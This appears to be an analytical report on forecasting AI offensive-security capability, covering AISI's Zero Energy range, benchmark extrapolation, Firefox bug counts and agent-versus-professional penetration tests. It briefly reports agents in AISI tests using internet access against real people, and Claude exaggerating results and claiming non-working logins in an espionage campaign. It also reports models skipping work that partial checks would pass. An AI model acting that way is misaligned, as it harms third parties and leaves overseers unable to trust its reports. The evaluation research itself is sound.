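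"The Last Ones" has an attack route that its designers built into the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted one in Zero Energy, so a model has to find its own. Evaluators therefore have no fixed list of steps to count, and the published results give the share of attempts that completed the whole attack.

| Model | Attacks completed | Median time | Median cost |
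|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

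Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true completion rate above about 74%. If the attack took 32 steps and the model had only one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time to reach that rate. More likely, the model retried steps that failed. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and repair their own tools, and GPT-6 Astra typically worked for nearly two days.

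GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but a shorter time limit of 24 hours would have shown a clear difference between them. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts would have counted as failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded.

Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended or than it would be in public use:

- AISI tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.
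- The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts.
- One of the security features built into Windows was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details.

Because of the configuration error, the models didn't have to get into the company's network from outside, though they still had to break into the research systems. A score of 100% therefore means completing an attack that begins partly inside the network, and a forecast based on these results can't cover the whole attack. The error matters less for comparing the three models, provided they all started with the same access.

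AISI plans to fix the error and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes don't address how well results from any simulated network apply to real ones.

### Fitting a curve to none and all

A jump from 0% to 100% between neighbouring models is a problem for the forecasting methods described so far, because neither figure has a finite log-odds. A logistic curve fitted to a model that always fails and a stronger one that always succeeds fits better the steeper it gets, and the best fit is vertical. Statisticians call this complete separation. Software may report an error or return a very large slope that means very little.

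One common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's record. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, the adjusted success rates would be 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a 625-fold increase in the odds of success. If each model had made 100 attempts, with GPT-5.6 Sol still failing every time and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeding every time, the increase would be about 40,000-fold. The estimated increase therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts.

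A forecaster can get a more useful figure by estimating how small the jump could have been. A model that fails all 12 attempts could have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that succeeds in all 12 could have a true rate as low as 74%. Going from 26% to 74% multiplies the odds of success by about eight.

Even that is much more than the time-horizon trend predicts. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months and the steepness b is 1, the odds should rise about 1.8-fold over those four months.

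The difference may arise because general security ability grew much faster than the trend, or because success on a single range rises much more steeply than the average over many tasks. Zero Energy can't separate the two explanations, because 12 attempts at one range still test only one task, and models often pass every attempt at a given task or fail every one.

Other tests of the same two models suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the jump. On Irregular's self-contained network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On tasks about avoiding detection, they succeeded 51% and 52% of the time. The odds of success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios rose about fourfold. The measured improvement from one model to the other therefore ranges from almost none to very large, depending on the test.

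Using the Zero Energy results, a forecaster who places the three models on a scale of capability scores can tell that the level needed for a 50% chance of success on this range lies somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The results don't show where in that gap it lies, or how quickly success rises around it. Testing a model whose score falls in the gap would help with both.

More ranges of varying difficulty would help even more, because models would start to solve them at different times and the share solved would rise gradually. With three ranges, that share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

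Cost and time can still distinguish models that complete every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's and took 64% less time. Evaluators could also rescore the existing attempts at lower time limits, such as 10, 20 or 40 hours, to get completion rates below 100%. However, cost and time can also fall without any gain in capability, when a developer cuts its prices or runs the model on faster hardware.

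A forecast can use the open-weight lag instead of a slope. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used a lag of 4 to 6 months to predict that open-weight models would probably match the Astra models' security abilities during 2027, Help Net Security reports. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release gives a date between mid-March and mid-May. If open-weight models repeat Kimi K3's pattern, they will first succeed on Zero Energy well before they can manage 12 out of 12.

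## What must hold for the trend to continue?

Haigh's forecast for open-weight models will be right only if their lag stays at 4 to 6 months. A forecast that extrapolates a time horizon or a capability score depends on more assumptions, but a forecaster can check each of them at least roughly.

| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Models keep improving at the same pace | Refit the trend after each major release, with and without the newest models |
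| One general ability governs the task | See whether models with equal general scores get equal security results |
| The test's tasks resemble the work | Measure easily checked tasks separately from the rest |
| Human time measures difficulty | Compare AI's success on different tasks of equal length |
| The task stays the same | Rebuild the test from recent software and rerun old models on it |
| Scores mean what they seem to mean | Keep some tasks private, and read through a sample of the successful attempts |

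### The pace of progress

Measured capability has risen steadily for years at a time, which is the main reason to extrapolate it. Ho and colleagues found that the scores of leading models rise in roughly a straight line over time, even though their method doesn't use release dates. They extended that line to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call this a naive forecast because it doesn't account for whatever drives the trend.

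The pace of AI capability growth has already changed once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit these records better than a single line. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% speed-up.

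A forecaster who extended the old trend line from April 2024 would have expected a gain of 14 points by December 2025, whereas the newer slope gives a gain of 26. The 12-point difference is roughly the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve. Such a curve would mean that progress is still speeding up.

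Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and checked each curve against later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish the growth rate.

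The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check the answers. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success as it practises. Capture-the-flag challenges are also easy to check automatically, so progress on them has probably sped up too. It is less clear whether progress on alert triage has, because the right answer there is often a matter of judgement.

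METR's time horizons also show an acceleration in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on what models can do, so both measures could be distorted in the same way.

The main argument for a slowdown is that larger training runs need more chips, electricity and money. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that growth in computing will slow within about three years, either because chip production hits limits or because investors stop increasing their spending so fast. It also reports that there are already signs of a memory chip shortage.

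*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a different reason. It estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and says this faster growth will probably end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing. A developer that uses 5% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses 50% can at most double it.

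Individual jumps may also be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing to train it. If so, later models would return to a slower pace. But the analysis contains only a guess at the amount, and that guess is close to the industry's long-term trend.

The strongest evidence for a further speed-up comes from AI's use in AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in late 2026 and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration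 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The 1.4 figure is more useful for predicting the best model from any company.

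Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises why METR thinks its figure could be too high or too low. The benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

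Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with public models alone, a forecaster could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, so security forecasts fitted only to public models could be too low.

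Developers might also choose to slow down. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Releases continued, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If every leading developer paused training for two months and then resumed at the old pace, every date in a forecast would be about two months later. If developers delayed releases but kept training, public models would fall behind the trend for a while and then jump.

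The forecast depends on how fast the time horizon grows. If a model succeeds at a 4-hour task 20% of the time, b is 1 and the time horizon doubles every 5 months, the success rate would be 57% after a year. It would be 36% at half that pace and 86% at 1.9 times that pace.

AISI's security forecasts were too low in 2026. According to Engadget, the institute had predicted that no model released that year would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress still exceeded them.

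### General ability and security ability

A forecast based on a general capability score assumes that a model's security results follow from its general ability. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 ties Claude Mythos*, AISI has warned that cyber capabilities are emerging from general improvements in AI. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. If security skill depended mainly on each company's special training, such close results in the same month would be a coincidence, though a less surprising one if both companies were training for security at the same time.

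Other results fit the assumption badly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the model's published benchmark results, puts GPT-6 Astra last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents, but well ahead of the others in offensive security. A forecaster who ranked the models by the first two results would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra's performance in a security test.

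Even closely related tests can predict each other poorly. SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons both measure software work, but when Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified alone to predict the time horizons, R² was negative, meaning that always guessing the average would have worked better. Few models had both results, so chance may explain some of this, but the result is still a reason not to use one coding benchmark as a stand-in for security.

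Training aimed at security would weaken the link between general scores and security results. On the earlier task curve for models A, B and C, a model with a capability score of 2.79 completes 50% of the items. If a developer's security training helped with the task as much as 0.2 points of general capability, without changing the general score, a model with a score of 2.79 would complete 68%, and a forecast from the old curve would be 18 percentage points too low. A forecast could also be too high if developers concentrate on mathematics, because general scores could then rise while security results hardly improve.

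Developers seldom disclose how much they train models for security, so forecasters must look for signs of it in test results. If newer models consistently do better on security tests than older models with the same general score, the task curve has shifted and needs refitting. Using Epoch AI's cyber score instead of a general score reduces this problem, though the cyber score is biased towards building exploits.

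### The mix of tasks

A test whose tasks differ from the real work can rank models correctly and still give the wrong figure for AI's share. Redwood Research's study suggests how large the error could be. Its author estimates that the 50% time horizon on one class of software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and now thinks well over 100 is plausible.

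These tasks have results that are quick and cheap to check, and they need few new ideas. He estimated that the horizon on them was between a month and several years as of March 2026, if the AI can spend about as much as hiring a human would cost. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

His explanation is that an AI can write tests for its own work and keep revising until the work passes. Bad decisions then do less damage, because the tests expose them. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that can be tested this way.

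The evidence for the 20-fold ratio is informal and includes two large software projects that the author ran himself, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He doesn't say what the projects were, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The direction of the difference is more credible than its exact size, because Epoch AI also found the clearest acceleration on work that software can check.

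He thinks horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. The following table applies both ratios to a hypothetical security test on which a model has a 2-hour horizon, with b set to 1.

| Type of 8-hour task | Time horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked (horizon 20 times as long) | 40 hours | 83% |
| Similar to the test | 2 hours | 20% |
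| Hard to check (horizon 2.5 times shorter) | 48 minutes | 9% |

If half of the job's tasks are easy to check and the other half are hard to check, the AI completes 46% of all the tasks. If only a tenth are easy to check, it completes 17%. The test result of 20% would greatly underestimate the AI's share of the first job and slightly overestimate its share of the second.

The ratios come from software engineering and may differ in security. Some security work does provide the same kind of feedback, since someone trying to exploit a flaw can usually tell whether the attempt worked. But an intruder trying to stay hidden often can't tell whether anyone has noticed. This may be one reason GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor by only one percentage point on Irregular's tasks about avoiding detection, while its results on multi-stage attacks more than doubled.

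A wrong ratio also shifts the forecast dates. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a 20-fold difference equals about 20 months of progress and a fourfold difference about 9. A forecaster who assumed a ratio of 4 when it was really 20 would expect success on easily checked tasks about 11 months too late. Redwood Research's author believes that each doubling on these tasks is now easier than the one before, because an AI that can keep correcting its mistakes has no obvious limit on task length. If he is right, the gap will widen.

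### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR needed a common scale because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems designed to take a full day. METR put all the tasks on one scale by how long they take people, assuming that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

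Nguyen and Fithian and Moss found that this presumption holds only loosely. Redwood Research's experiments suggest why. The setup that did months of work on the software projects made only a few days to a little over a week of progress in improving a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised. It struggled to find good ideas and choose between them.

A security task might take an expert 20 hours because it involves reading a lot of code or because it depends on one original idea. AI is likely to manage the first kind of task sooner than a forecast based on length would suggest, and the second kind later. These errors partly cancel in an average over many tasks, but they matter when forecasting a particular job.

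Progress can also depend on the success rate the forecaster chooses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured at the time, at nearly five hours. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Kwa and colleagues usually found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would have implied an 80% horizon of 48 to 72 minutes for Opus 4.5. A security team that needs reliable results would have gained much less from the model than its 50% horizon suggested.

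### Defenders, attackers and software change

Results are comparable across models because the test stays the same, but real security work changes over time. Help Net Security reports that the systems in Zero Energy have no software updates from September 2026 onwards. If AISI keeps the range unchanged, a model tested in 2028 will attack the same software as GPT-6 Astra did.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to make real networks harder to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists its advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnecting systems that don't need internet access, and taking old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Haigh admitted none of this advice was new. Many organisations have ignored it for years, so a forecaster shouldn't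 assume they will all follow it now.

If better defences make real attacks longer, the share of them that AI completes will grow more slowly than the share in a fixed test. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 5 months, while the length of a typical attack doubles every 10. The formula for the chance of success depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, which would then halve every 10 months instead of every 5. AI's share of real attacks would therefore grow at half the pace measured in the test. Defensive tasks can also get longer, because attackers learn what triggers an alert and change their behaviour.

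Results on ExploitBench may give a rough idea of how much a change of target matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze. The drop has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, the newer ones may be harder because defenders had already removed the easy ones, or OpenAI may have chosen harder problems because the old version no longer distinguished between models.

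Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by rebuilding the test every few months, using the same selection rules and only vulnerabilities published after the models' training. They would then run one old model on every edition. If its score fell each time, the task would be getting harder.

### Can we trust the scores?

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of contamination across widely used tests. Contamination makes AI's share look too high. If it adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, the slope of the trend doesn't change. But published solutions accumulate over time, so newer models have usually had more chance to learn them, which would make the trend too steep as well.

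Sarma and colleagues recommend private tests and tests that add new questions every month. AISI builds its own ranges, so a model is less likely to have seen the solution. However, a range that takes five months to build is hard to replace every time a model solves it.

A model can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to measure. On Zero Energy, a model passes by submitting a password record from the research network. The scoring rule doesn't check how the model got the record, and the configuration error let models skip part of the intended attack. A Redwood Research author found that Claude Opus 4.5 often left out large parts of long tasks. An automatic check that covers only some of the requirements would count such work as complete. Evaluators can catch both problems by reading the records of successful attempts, but this takes time when each attempt lasts many hours.

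These problems make scores too high, but a change in test conditions can make them too low. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In August 2026, AISI reported that some agents had used this access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed them around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. If the new conditions hold models back, a trend that joins results from before and after the change will understate progress.

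Having few long tasks can make estimates too high or too low. METR thinks the upper bound of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. A forecaster who took that upper bound seriously would have started more than two doublings ahead of one who used the central estimate.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is the wrong way to forecast much of the future. He accepts that it often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he would judge how hard they are in principle by how much computing and training data they need and how easily a developer can tell success from failure.

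As evidence, he cites people who judged future AI by the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer had written out the rules. Later in the decade, others described AI as a machine for making predictions. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do omits programming, mathematics, and answering questions. New methods soon gave AI abilities that each description had left out.

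This criticism applies to tasks such as Irregular's Elite challenges, where scores of zero leave no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster can still use Erdil's questions. Finding flaws in published software looks favourable for AI, because there is plenty of code to train on and a working exploit proves the flaw is real. Judging how much a flaw matters to a particular company looks less favourable, because the necessary information is private and the right answer may never become clear.

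But this kind of reasoning has a thin track record so far. Erdil's best-known example is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which nobody can score yet. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters of advanced AI have too few resolved predictions for anyone to judge their methods, and they call for independent tests of the influential models that forecast from computing power.

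A forecast can also depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Erdil estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from the computing needed to discover an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that up to 10³⁰ operations have been used so far and that at most 10⁴⁵ could be needed. He assumes the requirement is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 tenfold steps between them. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure is probably much higher. With an upper limit of 10³⁶, the same calculation would give 50% before the halving.

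Most of the past mistakes that Erdil lists were beliefs about what kind of work AI would ever be suited to, whereas the security forecasts by AISI and Lyptus fit curves to repeated measurements of tasks that models already partly complete. By Erdil's own argument, extrapolation is the better way to forecast such tasks over the next year or two. For Elite challenges, a forecaster could use his questions to judge which ones models are likely to solve first, and start fitting a curve once models begin to solve some of them.

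## Does a share measured in tests carry over to real security work?

Nearly all the trends so far come from tests. Researchers can check whether they carry over to real security work by giving AI agents and professionals the same job on a live system, or by counting what AI contributes where people already use it.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

Lin and colleagues took the first approach on their university network. They paid each of the ten professionals a flat $2,000, asked for at least ten hours' work, and gave people and agents the same kind of virtual machine. They built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them.

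Findings earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and for the technical skill needed to find and exploit them. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points. The winning professional scored 111.4 and the median professional 59.

An agent can rank high and still do a small share of the work. Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, and ARTEMIS found at least one that they all missed, so the known total is at least 50. ARTEMIS's nine valid findings were at most 18% of that total. The two professionals who found the most, with 13 each, found at most 26%.

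The version that came second used models from three companies and cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. The version mentioned earlier that cost $18 an hour ran only on GPT-5. It came seventh, and only six of its 11 findings were valid.

Results on Cybench gave little indication of how the agents would do on the live network.

| Agent | Cybench success | Valid findings on the live network | Live score |
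|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | – | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 |

With GPT-5, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent scaffolds scored within three percentage points of each other on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high as CyAgent on the live network. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but did slightly worse on the network. Each agent had only one scored run on the network, so this reversal between models could easily be chance. The gap between scaffolds is less surprising, because Lin and colleagues designed ARTEMIS to help a model plan and keep track of a long job, which a single small challenge hardly requires.

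In a follow-up experiment, the researchers chose four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed and gave the GPT-5 version hints about them. It found all four with at least one level of hint, but just one when told only which machine to examine. Its main weakness was recognising a promising lead. This suggests that capture-the-flag challenges also leave out much of that work, because they give the model a small target with a known weakness.

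The results also depended on the interface. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical control page that ARTEMIS couldn't use properly. The professionals gave up on an older server because their browsers couldn't load its page, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

Real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about this test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show how the agents would perform against active defenders.

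To make a forecast, researchers would need to repeat the study with later models, but they can't use the same network because the university has fixed the vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues suggest building replicas of such networks, which would let researchers extend the single comparison to a series of increasingly capable models.

### GPT-5 in hacking competitions

Live competitions also compare models with people, on new challenges that no model can have memorised. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three of them for *GPT-5 at CTFs*. It came 25th of 368 teams at ASIS CTF (one of the year's hardest events), 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF.

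The headline result, that GPT-5 beat 93% of the teams at ASIS, is again a rank, and it counts only teams that solved at least one challenge. Including all 715 registered teams raises the figure to 97%, even though the number of challenges GPT-5 solved stays the same. It solved ten challenges in total across the three events. At ASIS, it was in the top three for a third of the competition, then dropped in the ranking as other teams kept solving challenges.

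The solving times also show how much a time horizon depends on which human time is used. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography challenge that 8% of teams solved. The median time for human teams was 5 hours 52 minutes, and the fastest was 25 minutes. The clock started when the organisers published the challenge, so the median includes time that teams spent asleep or on other challenges. The task is 14 times as long when measured by the median as when measured by the fastest team, a difference equal to almost two years of progress at the doubling time Lyptus found.

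GPT-5 also had help from the researchers, who often pasted the challenges into ChatGPT by hand and, when a solution failed, showed the model the error message. In November 2025, they thought AI still needed human guidance to combine individual attacks into a whole operation. Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network without human help.

### AI's share of the bugs found in Firefox

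Real use provides more data than either comparison, and Firefox has the best public record of successive models searching the same software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 22 security bugs and Claude Mythos Preview with 271. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 more that OpenAI's tools helped to find. OpenAI then announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The two OpenAI counts may overlap.

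| Reported | Model or tools | Firefox vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI tools | 167 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

These counts can't be used to rank the models by capability, because the searches differed in other ways too. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 search over two weeks and covered nearly 6,000 files, whereas Mozilla ran the Mythos Preview search with software it had built in the meantime. Mozilla credits the improvement to both the models and this software. Each search also started after developers had fixed the bugs found in earlier ones. GPT-6 Cyber could therefore be much better than Mythos Preview at finding bugs and still find fewer.

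The proportion of high-severity bugs changed less than the total number of bugs. Mozilla rated 14 of Opus 4.6's bugs (64%) and 180 of Mythos Preview's (66%) as high severity. Anthropic compared the 14 with the 2025 total and described them as almost a fifth of it, but their share is about 16% when they are added to that total.

Giving the models the same bugs is a better test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the bugs it had found into working attacks, the model succeeded in only two cases after several hundred runs costing about $4,000. *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* (Aggarwal and Singh) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from the same Firefox vulnerabilities. Between the two models, the number of bugs found rose 12-fold and the number of working attacks rose 90-fold, so a forecast for one would have been badly wrong for the other. Anthropic had switched off some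 of the browser's protections in its test of Opus 4.6, so success there doesn't mean a model could attack an ordinary user's browser.

The 64% share given earlier for April 2026 leaves out some of AI's work because it counts only the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. Mozilla found another 111 bugs internally, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models, and older techniques such as automated testing with random input. Outsiders reported the remaining 41.

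| What counts as AI's work | Bugs | Share of the 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's bugs in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| All of Mozilla's bugs from Mythos Preview | about 308 | 73% |
| All of Mozilla's bugs from AI models | about 345 | 82% |
| The same, if all outside reporters also used AI | about 386 | 91% |

AI's work mostly added to other people's. If AI accounted for 345 of the fixes, its share rose to about 82%, and other sources accounted for about 78 fixes. Mozilla fixed only 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources in 2025, so the number from sources other than AI roughly tripled, perhaps partly because outside researchers were using AI themselves.

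### The espionage campaign

The best-known estimate of AI's share of a real attack comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, the company disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

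Anthropic's public summary applies this figure to the whole campaign, but its detailed report applies it to "tactical operations", which would leave out work such as choosing targets. The figure's unit is also unclear. An agent that sends thousands of requests will almost automatically have a high share of actions, but its share of whole attacks completed without human involvement is zero if a person has to approve each major stage.

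Anthropic was well placed to see what the attackers asked its model to do, but not what they did elsewhere. Security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces of the attacks, such as network addresses, that others could have used to check its account. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and a count of actions would include these failures.

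The campaign is still evidence that test scores can understate AI's usefulness to attackers. Lin and colleagues note that leading models were solving only about half or fewer of the tasks in common security benchmarks while real attackers were already using AI successfully. A person who supplies the missing step can use a model that would fail the whole task on its own. However, a single measurement of one campaign can't show a trend, and nobody can compare its figure of 80 to 90% with a later one unless Anthropic counts the work the same way.

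### How many vulnerabilities are there?

AI's share of the vulnerabilities found in Firefox is different from its share of all the vulnerabilities that exist there. Suppose people find 50 vulnerabilities in a program and AI finds another 150. AI has found 75% of the known vulnerabilities, but only 15% of the total if the program has 1,000, or 1.5% if it has 10,000.

The odds of AI's share of findings are the number AI found divided by the number everyone else found. Doubling AI's findings doubles the odds, whether the extra findings come from a better model or from running the old model on twice as many files. For Firefox in April, the odds were about 345 to 78, or 4.4. If Mozilla had run the same models on half as much code and they had found half as many bugs, AI's share would have been 69% instead of 82%.

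Biologists have a way to estimate a total they can't count. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, describe how the security researcher Dan Geer applied it to software. Suppose a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and releases them. A later catch of 62 frogs includes six marked ones, about a tenth. The original 41 were therefore probably about a tenth of all the frogs, which gives

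N = (41 × 62) / 6 = 424

To estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in a piece of software, two teams can search it independently and count the vulnerabilities that both find. If nearly everything the second team finds is new, many more probably remain.

On the university network, the ten professionals made 69 valid findings, covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Eight people found one of these and six found another, so the other 47 account for only 55 findings, and at least 39 of those 47 were found by only one person. Anne Chao's estimator, which ecologists use for such data, suggests a total of about 140 or more vulnerabilities on the network. ARTEMIS's nine would be about 6% of that total, compared with 18% when measured against the 49 the professionals found.

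Another method works when developers remove each flaw before the next search. If both searches take equal effort and find the same fraction of what is left, then finding n₁ flaws in the first and n₂ in the second implies an original total of

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, a quarter fewer, the first must have removed a quarter of the flaws, so there were 320 to begin with. In Aggarwal and Singh's hypothetical AI example, the searches find 800 and 720, which implies a total of 8,000.

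When the two results are close, the estimate is very unstable. A difference of 80 between the searches gives an estimate of 8,000 flaws, a difference of 40 gives 16,000, and a difference of 120 gives about 5,300. Chance alone could easily change the difference by 40.

The method also fails if the searches differ in quality. It gives a total of −2 for the 22 Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6 and the 271 from Mythos Preview, because the second search was much better and found far more bugs even after the first set had been removed. To estimate a total, a developer would have to run the same model twice with the same budget. The estimate would cover only the flaws that model can find, and a stronger model could find others. Two runs of one model also tend to find the same easy flaws, so the frog method would underestimate the total.

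Mozilla argues that the total number of bugs is at least limited. It says an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen from Mythos Preview. It expects that developers will be able to find all the defects in software designed for people to understand, but warns that programs could become too complex for people as AI writes more of the code. Some of the bugs AI found in Firefox were 15 or 20 years old, so the April total includes a backlog built up over decades. Once developers clear that backlog, AI will mostly find flaws in new code, and both its monthly count and its share of findings could fall even as the models improve.

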